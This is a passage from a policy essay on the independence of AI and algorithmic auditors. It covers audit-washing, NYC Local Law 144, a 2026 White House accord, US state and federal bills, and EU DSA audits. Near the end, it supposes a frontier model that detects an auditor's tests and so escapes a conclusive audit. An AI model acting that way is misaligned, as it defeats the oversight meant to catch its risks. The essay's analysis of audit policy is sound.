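Random assignment requires enough auditors who can do the same job. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. An expert on hiring tools may know nothing about biological weapons, so for some questions about frontier models a regulator might have only two or three teams to draw from. Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator willing to enforce them. Truthful audits would probably change a developer's behaviour much less if the law set no clear limit or nobody acted on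 the reports.

### What AI auditors report

The evidence about AI auditors is weaker and largely self-reported. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did closely related work. The study drew on ten interviews with leaders in the field and 152 survey responses, only 56 of them from people who had personally taken part in an audit.

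These auditors ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of conducting an audit as their biggest barriers. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said auditees had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, so the audit method usually depends on which auditor a company chooses.

In the survey, 82% of respondents thought the law should require companies to disclose at least the main results of an audit. But of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven provided any documentation and four provided results. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". A legal duty to publish would help her because clients could no longer get secrecy from a competitor. Publishing can also build an auditor's reputation.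 All the auditors whom several respondents named as the best in the field had published at least one audit.

The survey found that 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all AI systems. This is weak evidence that a requirement would be good policy, because many respondents conduct or study audits for a living. Their admissions about ignored recommendations and unpublished results are more believable. The sample was also heavily American, and the survey took place before most companies began using generative AI.

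### Audit-washing

A company may benefit from an audit even if it ignores the recommendations. In *Algorithmic Auditing*, Goodman and Trehu (2023) warn that the growing demand for audits could produce false assurance. They compare audit-washing to greenwashing, in which a company gains a reputation for protecting the environment through trivial steps. They think a bad audit can be worse than none because it can distract from a harm or even excuse it.

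When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google, for example, submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. Such an assessment compares a company with its own goals rather than with an outside standard.

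Facebook's civil rights audit shows that an independent auditor is not enough to prevent audit-washing. The company commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' 2020 report called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the auditors had no fixed standard that the company could fail, and Facebook had not promised to follow their advice. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make "every change they call for".

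A company can also advertise a good result that does not address the complaints against it. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, claimed to be "100% accurate" for all demographic groups, using a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. As Raji and colleagues point out, the claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had obtained people's photographs.

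Langenbucher proposes that auditors publish their methods and standards, and report each client's result as a short certificate or score. Readers could then notice if an auditor always used a lenient method. But they would not learn what the client had persuaded the auditor to leave out, so the certificate should also state who set the audit's scope.

### Auditors without a contract

Outside auditors do not depend on the organization they audit for income, but they also work without its permission. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in areas such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who investigate AI often get legal threats instead. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to the New York University researchers whose accounts it disabled. Instagram threatened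 the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

In the United States, outsiders have also worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that might apply to someone who breaks a website's terms of service by creating test accounts or collecting data automatically. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that breaking the terms of a consumer website is not in itself a crime under the act. But a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said courts were divided and that the issue "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do".

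A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The main reason for one is that an outsider who investigates a system bears the legal risk alone, although the public benefits from what she discovers. Even a small chance of a lawsuit may therefore stop a worthwhile investigation. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could help define the limits of this protection. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor, or failed to protect private data, could lose her credentials. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

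Companies can reasonably object that a data thief may also claim to be doing research. The conditions of a safe harbour should therefore be specific, for instance that the researcher use only test accounts and delete any personal data she collects by accident. Even with a safe harbour, the company can still block her accounts, so Raji and colleagues recommend controlled access for auditors who have been vetted, perhaps by an oversight board. They don't want to restrict this access to academics, whose interest in novel questions may differ from the concerns of the people a system affects.

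Outsiders also have an incentive to find fault, since a scandal brings a journalist or researcher more attention than a clean result. The journalist in the field scan said the team shares its method, data and code with the company before relying on a finding. This is a good safeguard because the company has a strong incentive to find any mistake.

### Comparing the remedies

Outsiders cannot do all the work that requires deep access, so reformers also want to make contracted auditors more independent.

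Pooled fees are the most direct remedy, especially if somebody other than the auditee also chooses the auditor. Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Legislators have been slower to accept the idea. The EU, for example, lets large online platforms select and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "urgently" exploring other ways to pay, but none of its eight next steps would change who pays for an audit. The main danger of a pool is that whoever runs it gains power over the auditors. A regulator that wanted a company to pass could stop giving work to auditors who were likely to fail it, which is a good reason to assign auditors at random.

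An oversight board modelled on the PCAOB would leave payment as it is but inspect the auditors' work. It could discover that a firm passes every client, a pattern that no individual client has reason to investigate. Raji and colleagues would also let the board decide whether to require rotation and whether to ban auditors from selling other services. The PCAOB does not publish certain defects in a firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix the defects, but leaves people who relied on the earlier audits uninformed.

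Accreditation determines who may audit, which the White House accord of September 2026 leaves open. It seems to achieve little alone, since auditors in Gujarat had certificates and still filed false reports. It is most useful when an oversight board can revoke it. In the field scan, 75 respondents ranked accreditation last among the proposed regulations. Costanza-Chock and colleagues acknowledge that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups, but still recommend considering it. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services. Several studies they cite found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality.

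An auditor may also go easy on a company because she hopes to work there, or because she has just left it and would be judging her friends' decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a cooling-off period before an auditor joins a company she has audited, and before a former employee audits the company she left.

Insurers could make good buyers of audits because they lose money if a careless auditor overlooks a risk. Credit ratings offer some indirect support for having someone other than the auditee pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Langenbucher expects insurers might insist on outside reviewers for AI. But insurers care only about losses they may have to cover, so they have little reason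 to look for discrimination that victims will never discover or to pay for studying a catastrophe far larger than their policy limits. They also need to know which harms their policies cover, and *Frontier AI Auditing* asks governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks.

Liability would let people who relied on a bad audit sue the auditor. Langenbucher describes how difficult this can be. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse used cheap industrial silicone in breast implants, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had certified its compliance with EU rules. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, and it left national courts to decide on damages. German courts cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts found it negligent for the same work.

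Strict liability, which would make an auditor pay even if she had done nothing wrong, would avoid disputes about what a careful auditor should have done. Langenbucher opposes it for AI because the standards are vague and an auditor often sees only part of a system. Auditors might demand excessive precautions, and insurance would be expensive. Goodman and Trehu warn that fear of liability could make audits useless unless the auditor knows what standards to apply. Liability for negligence is more sensible. An auditor who reports that she tested a system's safety filter should pay if she never did, but not merely because somebody later invented a new attack.

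### Would strict rules leave too few auditors?

All these rules could exclude people from a profession that already has too few. According to the German Marshall Fund's report, Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, said there were only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms. Many more companies now sell AI audits, but few people can judge the safety of a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer.

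How much conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of auditors depends on how legislators write them. Suppose 40 people could lead an audit, and five developers had each employed a different five of them in the past two years. Barring anyone who had worked for any developer in that time would leave 15. If the ban covered only audits of a person's former employer, each developer would still have 35 possible auditors. The narrower rule misses some conflicts, such as an auditor's hope of a job with a competitor, but it is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce.

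Stricter rules may also attract auditors if the pay is high enough. In both years of the Gujarat trial, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, probably because it paid better. Higher fees cannot quickly produce experts on frontier models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests firms could pool the expertise they have through subcontracting and consortia.

A legislature could immediately adopt other safeguards that do not exclude any auditors. It could require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient firm, and submit a sample of their work to back-checks. If some firms left the market because they could not pass the checks, the pool of auditors would be smaller, but companies could no longer hire those firms to approve their systems.

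## Audit duties in American law and commitments

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

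### What New York City asks of employers

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report mainly to an office there. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, explains that a tool meets this narrow definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a ranking tool's score 40% of the weight therefore needs an audit if interviews and references count for 30% each, but not if interviews count for 60%.

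A covered employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that it selected. If it scores them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The law does not require ratios for age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes this omission partly to industry lobbying.

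The median is a poor cutoff for a tool that helps employers pick a few top candidates. Equal shares of men and women may score above the median even if most of the highest scores, and so most of the interviews, go to men.

The final rule of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, also lets the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible for an employer with 500 applicants, because such a group would have fewer than ten people. But if 900 of 50,000 applicants are Native American, the auditor may leave them out too, although 900 people are plenty for a useful estimate. A minimum number of people would have been a better rule than a minimum share.

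The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. An applicant can ask for a human to review her application instead, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied as fully as one that publishes a ratio of 1, and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's drafters expected that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid employers with unfair tools, and employers to look for fairer ones. This assumes that applicants can find the audits and can afford to turn down a job because of them.

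### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may lawfully have posted no audit because it uses no such tool, or because it has decided that its managers give other factors more weight than the tool's output. It may also lawfully have sent its notices by email instead of posting them. Other employers may have broken the law, either because they had never heard of it or because they saw their results and decided not to publish them. An outsider who finds nothing on a website cannot tell these employers apart. The researchers call this "null compliance" and point out that they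 could measure a rate of compliance but not of non-compliance.

Because employers can decide whether the law applies to them, the published results are also hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study's 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but selective publication could produce a similar figure. Suppose 40 employers commission audits, and half of them get a ratio above 0.8. If 18 of those 20 publish their results, and only one of the other 20 does, about 95% of the published audits will show a ratio above 0.8.

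Employers have a strong reason to behave this way. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. The law does not specify, however, whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for plaintiffs. No federal body has promised employers any protection for figures that a local law makes them publish.

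Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more. By early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, but they found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so applicants often could not have checked whether a tool had become fairer since the previous year.

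### Drafting, enforcement and auditing

Some of the law's failures lie in its drafting, and even a well-staffed and energetic department could not have fixed them. The department could not have set a pass mark or made an employer stop using a tool. Nor could it have required anything of the vendors, who build the tools and hold most of the information about them, because the law places its duties on employers.

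Some of them were deliberate. In 2023 two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Data & Society in the United States, interviewed auditors and other people who knew the law. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, reports that early drafts would have made vendors and developers subject to audit, and that the definition of a covered tool changed during rounds of public comment and lobbying. One interviewee, who sold a "pre-audit" service, blamed a "quite heavy lobby from the larger employment companies". Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Many of the same researchers worked on the companion study of published audits, so their agreement that few employers complied is not independent confirmation. The low count from Gerchick and colleagues, a different team, is better support.

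The definition makes the law easy for employers to avoid. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that an employer can properly say the law does not cover it if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. The firm also describes state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly human recruiters treated them, and no law requires an audit of human recruiters.

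Enforcement failed too. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. His staff called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that they found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one.

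The difference between 17 and one suggests that the department could have found much more even under the law as written, though it can reply that the law gave it little to work with. The department relies on complaints, and *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to start investigations or demand records. An applicant who does not know that a tool rejected her has no reason to complain. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

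Better drafting and enforcement would have produced more audits, but not necessarily good ones. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits often lacked demographic data, combined data in ways that readers could not follow, and questionably used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Missing data can change the result. Suppose an auditor knows the sex of 600 applicants, and the tool selected 90 of 300 men and 81 of 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If they were 200 men and 200 women, and the tool selected 60 of the men and 30 of the women, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.74. The summary must give the number of applicants in the unknown category, so a careful reader would see that 400 people were missing, but not how the tool treated them. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that many of the audited tools could fall below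 the four-fifths threshold once missing data are accounted for.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how she gets access to the tool, what evidence she collects and how she interprets it. She may exclude data from certain periods if she discloses this. But she might not get the data she wants, because the employer who hires her has usually leased the tool from a vendor and cannot give her access to its internals.

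Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability and the groups that audits leave out among the law's main problems. They work for Eticas, an auditing company that sells software for complying with the law, so one might expect them to defend it.

Auditors told Groves's team that the law did create a standard test, and that some companies had adopted wider precautions they might otherwise have skipped. One interviewee called it "the first pancake", which is always bad but makes the later ones better. How much later laws improve on it depends on whether legislators copy only the test or the whole law.

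### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises from frontier developers instead of law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

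The accord is two pages long and sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
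4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording of the third layer matters most for auditing. The outsider must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so it writes the criterion for its own audit, as it does with its own safety policies. If a developer designs a monitor to review 1% of its agents' riskiest sessions, an auditor who finds that it does so can report that the monitor is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little.

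The fourth layer is better because, like the reforms that followed Enron, it gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers. But the clause covers only reports to the board. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a promise that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Unless a company chooses to publish its auditor's findings, the public can't check whether that confidence is justified.

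The signatories at first set no dates. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out the timetable:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
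| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Each company thus has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor hired early can warn the company that its draft standards are too weak, but if she helps write them, she will later be judging her own work. The White House statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the statement as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is a continuous job, much like the internal team's, whereas under the accord the auditor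 would independently check whether that team's controls work.

### What the accord leaves open

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. The audit itself could be anything from a two-week document review to years of work by embedded evaluators.

The accord also has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was "very hard" to have somebody "get into these models", although the agreement depends on outsiders doing that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and its text says it may make sense to turn the commitments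 into law over time.

The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to audit a frontier developer or what makes an auditor independent. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out its largest risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

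Both critics have a commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule that only accredited firms may audit frontier developers would bring it business and keep out some competitors. The gap is still real, since the accord defines none of these terms, but the critics' interest is a reason to judge each proposed remedy separately. Disclosing conflicts and publishing methods would help no matter who did the audit. Accreditation is more doubtful, because it could exclude non-profit evaluators that know more about frontier models than most accredited firms. Desai herself accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

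### State laws on frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, but neither requires an audit. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits from 2026.

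SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. This could give the White House accord some legal force. If a signatory committed in its framework to a yearly outside audit of its controls, or to delaying a release until it had fixed the problems the auditor found, California could enforce that commitment. The state could not, however, block a model because of an unfavorable assessment, and the company could change its framework as long as it published the new version with its reasons.

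New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A bad audit would therefore have had consequences, even though the bill left developers to judge the risk themselves. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced much of the text with requirements like California's. The law now relies on published frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, fines, and a new office in the state's financial regulator.

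A different approach is for the state to license private verifiers. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill to do this in California in 2025, SB 813. Under his original proposal, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers and could withdraw that approval. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries their models caused. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

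Under the proposal, a public official would decide who is fit to judge, a question the accord leaves open. Companies would also have a reason to volunteer, because they would gain legal protection against claims by the people their models harm, but this is the trade that worries Kaminski about risk regulation in general. Verifiers competing for the same few developers would have the usual reason to be lenient, so the state would have to inspect their work. A developer that failed, or never applied, could still deploy its model, but without the legal protection.

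### Federal orders and bills

The federal executive has avoided measures that could delay a release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China.

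The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in the AI policy database AGORA. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July. If Congress adopted it in a broad form, it could remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act without requiring any federal audit in their place.

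Congress has its own bills, but at the end of September Duball described it as being at an impasse. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to making deployment depend on an examination. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems, and a developer that deployed one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing score, so a developer whose system did badly could still deploy it. The department would later recommend a more permanent system to Congress.

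The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, is much milder. It would have NIST, a government body that does not sell audits, write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. The act could not stop a release, but it would begin to fill the gap that Desai describes.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. Legislators should read these clauses knowing that a frontier developer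 has an interest in how easily the government can stop its products.

| Measure | Status | Is an audit required? | By whom? | Can a bad result stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Yes, every year | A firm the employer hires | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Promised | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | Only if the company decides to stop |
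| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Nobody | Only if the company's own framework says so |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 2027 | No | Nobody | No |
| SB 813, as introduced | Not passed in 2025 | No, certification is voluntary | A private body the state approves | No, but the developer gets no legal protection |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | Government testing | Department of Energy | No, but refusing to take part can |
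| VET AI Act | Introduced in 2024 | No | Evaluators who follow voluntary guidelines | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026, under revision | It provides for evaluators | Evaluators without a licence | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

The two proposals that could keep a model off the market differ on who bears the burden of proof. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires a developer to take part in testing before it may deploy, while Anthropic's draft lets the developer deploy unless the government can prove its case. The difference matters most when an auditor cannot reach a conclusion, for instance because the model detected her tests. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would then stay on sale because she would have no evidence to show a court.

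## Audit duties in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with it, but they can keep operating whatever the audit finds. The EU's AI Act makes assessment a condition of selling a high-risk system, though the company selling the system often does the assessment itself.

### The yearly audit of a large platform

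The DSA's audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nineteen services, including Facebook, TikTok, X, Amazon and Wikipedia, published their first audits in late 2024. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the rules for these audits, which fit into a yearly cycle:

1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights. It must then take measures against them.
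2. It hires an auditor and gives her access to its data, staff, premises and algorithms. She examines the risk assessment and the platform's other duties, from handling complaints to labelling advertisements.
3. She reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes her overall opinion negative.
4. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.
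5. The platform publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its response, with confidential details removed.
6. The European Commission can use the findings when it decides whether to demand information, investigate or impose a fine.

The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and she must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. She may audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat.

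The public has to wait until step 5 to see a platform's risk assessment. When someone asked the Commission for one earlier, it refused, partly to protect the unfinished audit. The European Ombudsman was not convinced that an audit in progress justified a general presumption of secrecy.

An audit does not bind the European Commission. In its rules for auditors, the Commission wrote only that their findings can "meaningfully inform" its supervision. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 58 requests for information since the act took effect, which led to 15 investigations. Three of those had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine, which the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

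### What the audits concluded

Most platforms fail their audits. In the second round, published in late 2025, KPMG found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how people see these reports, but its figures make its own clients look bad.

The overall opinions make compliance look worse than it is. Auditors reached a negative conclusion on only 6% of individual duties, down from 11% the year before. But around 80 duties may apply to a platform, and failing one is enough for a negative overall opinion. If each of 80 duties had an independent 6% chance of failure, more than 99% of platforms would get a negative opinion. If the chance fell to 3%, about 91% still would. In the first round, Apple's App Store met 77 of its 81 duties and Booking.com met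 33 of its 80, but both get a negative overall opinion under this rule, so readers need the conclusions on individual duties to see the difference.

Large platforms have to report how many users they suspend and how their disputes with users end, but even for this duty, counts of compliance differ. In the first round of audits, Zornetta lists one of 17 platforms as failing the duty and six as partly compliant, while KPMG classes about 36% of the opinions as negative. KPMG probably counts most of the partly compliant platforms as failures.

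The audits did expose faults. Deloitte recalculated Zalando's content moderation figures from internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. It could not verify LinkedIn's figures because the company had no inventory of the systems that produced them. In the second round of audits, 43% of platforms failed the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest the decision.

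Wikipedia had the only clean record in the first round of audits and the largest share of negative opinions in the second. Its auditor was Holistic AI, the company that Koshiyama and Kazim founded. KPMG counted each of the auditor's verdicts on an article of the law as a verdict on every duty in that article, so the change may look larger than it was.

### Did large audit firms dilute the methods?

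Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned before the first reports appeared that large audit firms might reduce ambitious research methods to a standard service. Researchers often have to invent a method for the platform they study, such as creating fake accounts and recording what the platform shows them, while large firms prefer procedures they can repeat for many clients.

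According to Terzis and his co-authors, the DSA lets platforms shape their own audits. The platform supplies the benchmarks, and an auditor who wants better ones can add comments and still reach a positive conclusion. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, but the term has no firm definition. They may also leave out anything they could not audit, as long as they explain why. Specialists can join as subcontractors, but they have little reason to insist on an awkward finding because they depend on the large audit firm for their next job.

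Much of this came true. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). On systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and documents. For example, they recommended clearer policies on when a new feature is major enough that the platform has to assess its risks before launch, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed an assessment.

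Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY audited Facebook against the text of the DSA and any definitions Meta had supplied. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block as the first penalty. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient, but he found no case in which EY had called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

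Auditors were no more ambitious with algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. YouTube's auditors said they had validated its method of telling minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures. For Facebook and Instagram, reasonable certainty was based on the age the user had entered, so a child who claimed to be an adult would not count as a minor. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not confirm whether its controls over recommendations had worked all year. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics.

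Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users. An auditor could create accounts that behave like 14-year-olds with different hobbies, and check whether the advertisements shown to each account match its hobby. This would test the platform's actual behaviour rather than its documentation. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. But EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, so it is unlikely that they tested the algorithms in depth.

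Other evidence counts against the theory. Terzis and colleagues doubted that a large firm would readily publish a negative report on a client as big as Meta or Google, yet large firms gave many negative opinions. Deloitte, for example, found that Booking.com had failed 17 duties. The firms were strict when they could count something or check a document, but lenient when they would have had to judge an algorithm or a risk to society.

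Smaller auditors did not clearly do better. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. It also tested how readable X's terms of service were and disclosed the benchmark it used. But it concluded that X gave outside researchers proper access to public data, while the Commission's preliminary findings said the opposite. An auditor specializing in AI, not an accounting firm, gave Wikipedia its perfect score.

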